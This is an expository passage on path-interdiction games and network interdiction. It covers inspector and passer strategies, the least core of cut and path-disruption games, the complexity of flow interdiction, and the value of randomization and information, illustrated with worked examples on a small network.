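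The attacker can again cut the network at a random distance from s, now drawn uniformly between 0 and λ, and occupy the edges of that cut. An edge e is in the cut with probability at most (1/p(e))/λ, so checking it succeeds with probability at most 1/λ.

One run of Dijkstra's algorithm gives both strategies. The algorithm reaches the vertices in order of their distance from s, and each time this distance increases, the edges leaving the vertices reached so far form one of the attacker's cuts. The increase divided by λ is the probability of using that cut. Baïou and Barahona point out that this makes the ellipsoid method unnecessary.

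In the example with the usual detection probabilities, the lengths are 4 for s→a and s→b, 1 for a→b and a→t, and 2 for b→t. The paths s→a→t, s→b→t and s→a→b→t have lengths 5, 6 and 7, so the value is 1/5. The inspector checks s→a with probability 4/5 and a→t with probability 1/5. Both a and b are at distance 4 from s, and t is at distance 5. The attacker therefore occupies {s→a, s→b} with probability 4/5 and {a→t, b→t} with probability 1/5.

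| Edge checked | p | Probability that the attacker occupies it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 0.25 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| s→b | 0.25 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| a→b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a→t | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| b→t | 0.5 | 1/5 | 1/10 |

A passer benefits from a wide network, with many separate paths, while an attacker hiding on a cut benefits from a long one. With perfect detection, the value of the attacker's game is 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of edges on a shortest path. In the network of 20 vertices with an edge between every pair, a passer is caught one time in 19, but an attacker on a cut is always caught, because every cut includes the direct edge from s to t and the inspector can check that edge.

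### Coalitions that block every path

In the corresponding cooperative game, owners earn a reward for blocking traffic, so a coalition has value 1 if its edges contain a cut. Aziz and Sørensen treat this game as the dual of the path game, because a coalition can separate s from t exactly when the other owners cannot connect them. The least core contains the divisions of the reward that make the smallest total share on any cut as large as possible. Finding such a division is the inspector's problem in the cut game with perfect detection, so the worst shortfall is 1 − 1/ℓ.

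The vertex version came first, in *Path Disruption Games* (Bachrach and Porat, 2010), where agents at the vertices place checkpoints to stop an adversary from travelling from s to t. *Cost of Stability and Least Core in Path-Disruption Games* (Persien, Rey and Rothe, 2016) shows that the worst shortfall in the least core is (ℓ − 2)/(ℓ − 1) = 1 − 1/(ℓ − 1). A shortest path has ℓ − 1 vertices between s and t, and every blocking coalition includes at least one of them, so sharing the reward equally among them gives each such coalition at least 1/(ℓ − 1). No division does better, because grouping the vertices by their distance from s yields ℓ − 1 disjoint blocking coalitions.

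An outside sponsor could keep all the agents together by adding to the reward. The smallest subsidy that works, called the cost of stability, is ℓ − 2, because the total is then enough to pay 1 to every intermediate vertex on a shortest path. In an example by Persien and colleagues, the coalitions {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} can each block the adversary and a shortest path has three edges, so the worst shortfall is 1/2 and the cost of stability is 1.

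According to Aziz and Sørensen, Bachrach and Porat had claimed that finding the least core of this game is NP-hard. Aziz and Sørensen disproved the claim by giving a polynomial-time algorithm. For any proposed division, the coalition with the largest shortfall is the vertex cut with the smallest total share, which a maximum-flow calculation finds. With this test, the ellipsoid method can compute the least core in polynomial time. The algorithm also handles checkpoints that cost money by adding each vertex's cost to its share before finding the smallest cut.

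Rey, Rothe and Marple (2017), in *Path-Disruption Games*, note that finding a minimum-cost set of vertices that separates every adversary from its target takes polynomial time for one or two adversaries. For three or more, deciding whether a separating set exists within a given budget is NP-complete.

Baïou and Barahona also define a cooperative game in which the value of a coalition is the largest number of edge-disjoint cuts it contains. Checkpoints can fail, so a coalition that makes the adversary cross several of them has a better chance of detection than one that makes the adversary cross only one. If a path from s to t exists, the core of this game is nonempty and consists of all the ways to send one unit of flow from s to t along paths with the fewest edges. The nucleolus spreads this flow as evenly as possible, and a sequence of minimum-cut calculations finds it. In the example, it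 gives 1/2 to every edge except a→b, which gets nothing.

A later paper, *Network disconnection games*, proposes using the nucleolus to identify the most important places for checkpoints. It assumes that the adversary takes a path with the fewest edges, and the advice can fail badly if the adversary takes a longer one. Suppose the only ways from s to t are a direct edge and a route of three edges. Every cut contains the direct edge, so the nucleolus of the disconnection game gives that edge the whole reward. An interceptor who inspects only that edge never catches a passer who takes the longer route. The nucleolus of the path game gives 1/2 to the direct edge and 1/6 to each of the other three. Inspecting the edges with these probabilities catches the passer with probability 1/2 on either route.

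## How the game relates to network interdiction

Network interdiction covers problems in which one side spends limited resources to damage or watch a network that an opponent uses. The subject is older than the path game. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, suggest that the earliest example may be a declassified 1955 RAND report for the US Air Force on the Soviet railway network. In most interdiction problems the interceptor acts first and the opponent sees the result before choosing a route, whereas in the path game neither player sees the other's choice.

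### Who sees what

The table gives the catch probability in the example network, with the usual detection probabilities, under three assumptions about what the players see. Two inspectors must watch different edges.

| What the players see before choosing | One inspector | Two inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| The passer sees the inspected edges | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither sees more than the other's probabilities | 1/3 | 6/11 |
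| The interceptor sees the chosen path | 1/2 | 5/8 |

If the passer can see where the inspector is, a single inspector catches nobody, because no edge lies on all three paths and the passer can choose a path that avoids the inspector. If the interceptor instead sees the passer's path before placing the inspector, it chooses the edge on that path with the highest detection probability. The paths s→a→t and s→a→b→t each have an edge where detection is certain, so the passer takes s→b→t and gets through half the time.

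An interceptor with one inspector therefore gains 1/3 from secrecy, but one with two inspectors gains only 6/11 − 1/2 = 1/22. Two inspectors can stand openly at a→t and b→t, covering every path, so the passer's best option is to risk the weaker detection at b→t.

An informant may also tell the passer where a single inspector is. If this happens with probability q, the passer escapes for certain in those cases and otherwise plays as before, so the value of the game falls from 1/3 to (1 − q)/3. The interceptor's best plan stays the same, but if q is 0.1, the interceptor catches the passer a tenth less often.

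### Announcing the probabilities

A passer who knows the interceptor's optimal plan gains nothing, because all three paths carry the same 1/3 risk of detection. By the minimax theorem, the value is 1/3 whichever player announces a mixed strategy first. If the first player must instead announce a single edge or path, the value is 0 when the interceptor goes first and 1/2 when the passer does.

The disagreement over whether Washburn and Wood's game is sequential or simultaneous therefore need not affect its value. *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (Dahan and Amin, 2016), for instance, describes the passer as leading and the interceptor as following. The value in the example is still 1/3 if the passer commits to probabilities. If the passer commits to an actual path and the interceptor sees it, the game is different.

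A smuggling ring with many couriers can use the probabilities as proportions for dividing its cargo, sending a third through a and two thirds through b. Even if the police know these proportions, one inspection intercepts at most a third of the cargo on average. The divided cargo is a flow, and much of the interdiction literature is about such flows.

### Three classical interdiction problems

In Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), an enemy sends as much as possible through a network, and an interdictor with limited resources blocks some of the edges to minimize that maximum flow. The capacities are physical, so a wide road has a high capacity. In the path game, an edge has a high capacity 1/p because its detectors are poor, which need not be related to how much traffic it can carry.

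Physical capacities also change what an open action can achieve. Suppose each road in the example can carry one lorry-load a night, so two loads get through. If the interceptor openly closes s→a, only one load gets through, because the other route is already full. In general, if every edge has capacity 1 and a smallest cut has c edges, closing k of them leaves c − k loads. The interceptor gains nothing by acting secretly, since the passer can send one load along each of c separate paths and lose at most k. In the path game, other roads always have room for the single passer, so an open inspection achieves nothing unless every path uses the inspected edge.

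With a single closure, the interceptor can try each edge in turn and compute a maximum flow for what remains. Planning several closures is much harder. *Protection of flows under targeted attacks* (Matuschke, McCormick and colleagues, 2016) reports Wood's proof that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. This is true even if every edge takes the same resources to remove and the interceptor may remove part of an edge's capacity.

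In *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (2002), Israeli and Wood studied another classical problem, making the opponent's journey longer. Suppose the example's roads are 10 km long on s→a and a→t, 5 km on a→b, and 25 km on s→b and b→t. The shortest route is then s→a→t, at 20 km. Closing a→t lengthens the journey to 40 km, because the traveller can still cross from a to b, and closing s→a lengthens it to 50 km. The traveller always arrives, and the interceptor's payoff is the distance travelled, which the path game ignores. According to Ketkov and Prokopyev, choosing the best k edges to block is also NP-hard in this problem.

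The path game is most closely related to the problem of placing sensors to catch a smuggler who then takes the most reliable route, the one with the best chance of getting through undetected. Morton, Pan and Saeger's 2007 work on nuclear smuggling is an example. Suppose that without sensors, local police miss the smuggler with probability 0.9 on each edge. Each short route has two edges, so the smuggler gets through on either one with probability 0.81. One visible sensor doesn't change this, because the smuggler can take the other short route.

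With the logarithmic edge lengths used earlier for intruders, the most reliable route is a shortest path. A sensor lengthens its edge, and a perfect sensor effectively removes it. Placing several perfect sensors therefore means removing edges to lengthen a shortest path, so sensor placement in general is at least as hard as that edge-removal problem.

| Problem | Payoff | What happens to an edge | What the passer knows | Planning for several edges |
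|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path game | chance of a catch | someone inspects it during one crossing | the probabilities | polynomial with perfect detection |
| Reducing the maximum flow | amount that gets through | it loses capacity | which edges are closed | strongly NP-hard |
| Lengthening the shortest path | length of the best open route | it closes or becomes slower | which edges are closed | NP-hard |
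| Placing sensors | chance of evasion on the safest route | it gets a lasting sensor | where the sensors are | NP-hard |

### What the interceptor gains by randomising

Secrecy can help the interceptor in flow interdiction when edge capacities differ. In *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013) let the interceptor remove a randomly drawn set of Γ edges. The passer, who ships goods in bulk, knows the probabilities but not the draw, and chooses a flow that maximizes the expected amount delivered.

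The interceptor provably does exactly as well as it would if the passer had to fix the flow and the interceptor saw it before choosing which edges to remove.

1. The passer gains nothing by choosing among several flows at random. The average of those flows is itself a permitted flow, and it delivers at least as much.
2. The minimax theorem then allows the players to swap places. A random removal followed by the best flow gives the same value as a fixed flow followed by the worst removal.

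The first step fails for a passer who must take a single path, because the average of two paths isn't a path. So in the example, seeing the path raised the value from 1/3 to 1/2, but seeing the proportions of a divided cargo would not have raised it.

The result holds for two versions of the problem. In the path-based version, goods on a path are lost if the interceptor removes any of its edges. In the edge-based version, the passer can reroute goods after the removal, as long as no edge carries more than originally planned. A network of the kind Bertsimas and colleagues use shows the difference. Sixty narrow roads, each with capacity 1, and one motorway with capacity 90 lead from s to a depot. Three roads of unlimited capacity lead from the depot to t. The interceptor closes two roads.

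| What the passer can do | Best closures | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|
| See the closures, then plan | the motorway and one narrow road | 59 |
| Plan first, then reroute within the planned amounts | two of the three wide roads, at random | 50 |
| Plan first, with no rerouting | the motorway and one wide road at random | 40 |

Without closures, 150 units would arrive. Closing two of the three wide roads would have no effect if the passer knew which two, because all 150 units could take the third. If the two roads are chosen at random, only a third of the goods arrive, because the passer has to divide them among the three roads without knowing which one will stay open.

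Bertsimas and colleagues prove that randomising never reduces the delivered amount by a factor of more than Γ + 1, and that no smaller bound holds in general. Consider a depot with 100 narrow roads leading in and four wide roads leading out. An interceptor who openly closes three roads leaves 97 units. One who closes three of the four wide roads at random leaves 25 on average, a factor of 3.88 lower. As the number of narrow roads grows, the factor approaches 4, the bound for Γ = 3.

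The path game shows a milder form of this with one inspection and perfect detection. If c is at least 2, every passer escapes a visible inspection, while a fraction 1 − 1/c escape a hidden one. That fraction is at least 1/2, so secrecy can at most halve the number of escapes. But it also raises the fraction caught from 0 to 1/c, so randomising looks much more valuable when measured by catches than by escapes.

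### Where the difficulty begins

With Γ = 1, the two versions of the flow problem are the same, and a small linear program solves them. If the interceptor removes edge e, the passer loses exactly the flow on e, as long as the flow has no loops. The passer therefore maximises the total flow minus the largest flow on any edge. If the total is fixed at 1 and no capacity binds, this is the same linear program the passer solves in the path game with perfect detection.

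For larger Γ, Bertsimas and colleagues describe an approximate method. The passer limits the flow on every edge to θ and chooses θ to maximise the total flow minus Γθ, since removing Γ edges destroys at most Γθ. In the network with the motorway, the best limit is 30. The passer sends 90 units, 30 on each wide road, and at least 30 arrive whatever the interceptor does. The true optimum without rerouting is 40. For Γ = 2, the optimum is at most 4/3 times the result of this method, and this example reaches that bound.

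Solving the edge-based version exactly takes polynomial time for any fixed Γ but is strongly NP-hard if Γ can grow with the network. Bertsimas and colleagues state that the path-based version is NP-hard for every fixed Γ of at least 2, relying on a 2007 proof by Du and Chandrasekaran. Disser and Matuschke (2017), in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, found a flaw in that proof, which reopened the question for fixed Γ.

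Du and Chandrasekaran showed that it is NP-hard to check whether a proposed solution of the dual linear program satisfies all its constraints. A general theorem links such checks to optimisation, but only if the objective can be any linear function, and *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (2017) points out that the objective here has a very specific form. *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction* (2025) adds that the networks in the old proof have cuts of only two edges. An interceptor who removes two edges can block all flow in such a network, so the optimum is zero and easy to compute.

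Disser and Matuschke gave a new proof that the path-based problem is NP-hard when Γ is part of the input, even if the network has only polynomially many paths. They also showed that requiring whole-number flows makes the problem NP-hard even for Γ = 2, although an efficient algorithm exists for Γ = 1. However, *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* reports that many instances are tractable in practice, partly because good solutions often use few paths.

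The path game with k inspectors and perfect detection does not have this difficulty, and its value is k/c for k up to c. A passer in the path game can spread the traffic evenly over c separate paths. Physical capacities may force a shipper to put more on some roads than on others, and the interceptor then has to choose among targets that interact.

Matuschke and colleagues avoid the difficulty differently. Their interceptor is a thief who pays an edge-dependent price for each unit stolen. The thief's best plan is to rob each path at its cheapest edge, starting with the cheapest paths, until the budget runs out. The passer's best flow then takes polynomial time to compute. Closing an edge blocks every path through it, so the best set of closures depends on how the paths overlap, whereas robbing one path does not affect the others.

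### Transport and attack costs

Dahan and Amin replace the limit on the number of edges attacked with a charge for each one. The passer sends any flow that fits the edge capacities, earns p₁ for each unit that arrives and pays to transport every unit sent. The interceptor can attack any set of edges, earns p₂ for each unit lost and pays an amount equal to the capacity of each edge attacked. The passer cannot reroute goods after an attack.

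The game isn't zero-sum, but it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game because neither player's costs depend on what the other does, as with Szeszlér's inspection costs.

Let α be the transport cost per unit on the cheapest path. Dahan and Amin assume that some maximum flow uses only paths with this cost. The equilibrium then depends on two comparisons.

| Values | Passer | Interceptor |
|---|---|---|
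| p₁ < α | sends nothing | attacks nothing |
| p₁ > α and p₂ < 1 | sends a cheapest maximum flow | attacks nothing |
| p₁ > α and p₂ > 1 | sends a cheapest maximum flow with probability 1/p₂, otherwise nothing | attacks a whole minimum cut with probability 1 − α/p₁, otherwise nothing |

The last row gives one equilibrium. There may be others, but the expected amounts sent and delivered are the same in all of them. Take the example network with capacity 1 and transport cost 1 on every edge. The two short paths carry a maximum flow of 2, and α is 2. If p₁ is 6 and p₂ is 2, the passer sends both units half the time, and the interceptor attacks a minimum cut two thirds of the time. When the passer sends the goods, a third of them arrive on average, so the passer earns 6 · 2/3 = 4, which equals the transport cost. An attack costs 2 and destroys one unit on average, which is worth 2 to the interceptor.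 Both players therefore earn zero on average.

On average, one unit leaves and 1/3 of a unit arrives. If the goods become twice as valuable to the passer, so that p₁ is 12, the passer sends as much as before, but the interceptor attacks five times out of six, and the average amount that arrives falls to 1/6 of a unit.

In the path game, an interceptor with one inspector keeps secret where it will inspect, whereas the interceptor in Dahan and Amin's game can block the whole cut and keeps secret whether it will attack at all. Dahan and Amin note that on a single edge their game is equivalent to a known model of fare inspection, in which a passenger decides whether to buy a ticket and the transit authority decides whether to check.

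In their later game, Dahan and colleagues drop the assumption about the cheapest paths and let attack costs vary freely. They find an equilibrium in polynomial time by solving a minimum-cost circulation problem, a standard network flow problem, and contrast this with the NP-hard problem of choosing a fixed number of edges. Their interceptor can attack several edges of the same path at once, so a single minimum cut no longer identifies all the critical places.

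### Watching the passer move

A game with a single simultaneous choice leaves out what the players learn and do along the way. Suppose the interceptor in the example can see the passer's first step and then send an inspector to any edge still ahead. If the passer goes to b, the inspector goes to b→t and succeeds half the time. If the passer goes to a, the inspector has to guess between a→t and a→b. Detection is certain on both edges, so the inspector again succeeds half the time. The value is therefore 1/2, the same as if the interceptor had seen the whole path.

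However, the inspector may arrive too late. Suppose an inspector sent before the journey starts always arrives in time, while one sent after the first step arrives in time with probability r. Acting early guarantees 1/3 and waiting guarantees r/2, so waiting is better only if r is above 2/3. The passer can hold the interceptor to the larger of these two numbers by taking each of the three paths equally often. Mixing only s→a→t and s→b→t works just as well in the original game but is worse here, because an interceptor who sees the passer go to a knows that the next edge is a→t.

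*Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) studies this trade-off in general. An attacker walks towards one of several targets while a defender watches and then commits its forces to one of them. The defender gets nothing for protecting the wrong target, and if it protects the right one, its chance of success depends on how far the attacker still has to go. A defender's strategy specifies, for every path the attacker might take, when to stop watching and which target to protect. The number of strategies is enormous, so Bernardini and colleagues simulate many rounds in which each player adapts to the other's past play, a method that converges to an equilibrium.

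The passer may also learn where inspectors are along the way. Suppose that in the example the passer sees inspectors only on the edges leaving the current vertex. The passer can then escape every time by going to a unless s→a is inspected, and from a taking a→t if it is clear and a→b→t if it is not. Without the edge a→b, a passer at a who saw an inspector on a→t would still have to cross it, and the value would be 1/3 again. When inspections are hidden, removing a→b does not change the value.

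A traveller who sees only nearby roads can also be led onto a worse path. In *Dynamic maximum capacity path interdiction with asymmetric information* (Aman, Tayyebi and Abdolahzadeh, 2026), an attacker sees only the roads leaving the current vertex and always takes the one with the largest capacity. A defender who knows the whole network reduces road capacities as the attacker advances. In the paper's worked example, spending the whole budget early diverts the attacker onto a path of capacity 5, while waiting lets the attacker reach a vertex whose exit the defender can then reduce from capacity 4 to 1. The paper solves the problem in strongly polynomial time, whereas the similar problem for shortest paths is NP-hard. This is probably largely because the attacker follows a fixed rule and doesn't anticipate the defender's changes.

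In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026), a traveller has a private destination, and an adversary who raises edge costs during the journey has private limits on which changes it can make. Each player uses Bayes' rule to infer the other's secret from the moves so far. The traveller may reveal its destination by taking a direct route to save cost, and the adversary may reveal what else it can do when it closes a road to do damage. In the path game, each player moves only once, so neither can use such clues. Rostobaya and colleagues compute approximate equilibria with a version of the double-oracle method, which they had to adapt because the journey has no fixed length.

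Ketkov and Prokopyev study a related problem with repeated journeys, in which the interceptor doesn't know the whole network and learns about edges only when the passer uses them. In each round the interceptor blocks the k edges, among those it knows, that would lengthen the journey most. The passer sees the blocked edges and chooses a path. Always taking the shortest open path reveals important edges to the interceptor, so the passer can do better by taking a longer one first. Planning just two rounds is NP-hard for the passer, even on networks where the interceptor's problem is easy. Revealing information is less of a concern in the path game, because both players know the network and an optimal strategy keeps its guarantee even if the opponent has a complete record of past journeys.

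### Moving checkpoints and fixed sensors

The path game is a useful benchmark even where its assumptions don't quite hold, because one maximum-flow calculation solves it and its value, 1/K, still gives a bound when only one side knows more than the game assumes. If smugglers sometimes spot the checkpoint, 1/K is an upper limit, because extra information for the passer alone can't raise the value of a zero-sum game. If the interceptor has scouts watching the roads, 1/K is a lower limit, because extra information for the interceptor alone can't lower the value. The game may be a close approximation for roadblocks that the police move every night.

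The game describes a permanent radiation detector at a border crossing much less well. Suppose the interceptor in the example draws a site for one sensor from the optimal strategy and then leaves the sensor there. The first smuggler faces the intended risk of 1/3. If the smugglers learn where a catch happens, they avoid that edge afterward, so the sensor makes at most one catch. An inspector who draws a new edge for each crossing would catch ten smugglers on average over thirty crossings.

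Using the game's optimal plan to place visible sensors can even be worse than ignoring the game. With two inspectors on different edges, the optimal hidden plan sends them to a→t and b→t with probability 6/11, and otherwise to b→t and either s→b or a→b. If a planner draws one of these pairs and installs visible sensors there, a smuggler finds s→a→t unguarded with probability 5/11. The catch probability is then only 6/11 · 1/2 = 3/11, whereas always putting the sensors at a→t and b→t gives 1/2. Fixed, visible sensors are therefore better modelled by letting the smuggler see them before choosing a path. The identical black boxes that Nehme proposed would make the situation more like the path game, but only if smugglers can't tell which boxes are empty and the real detectors keep moving.
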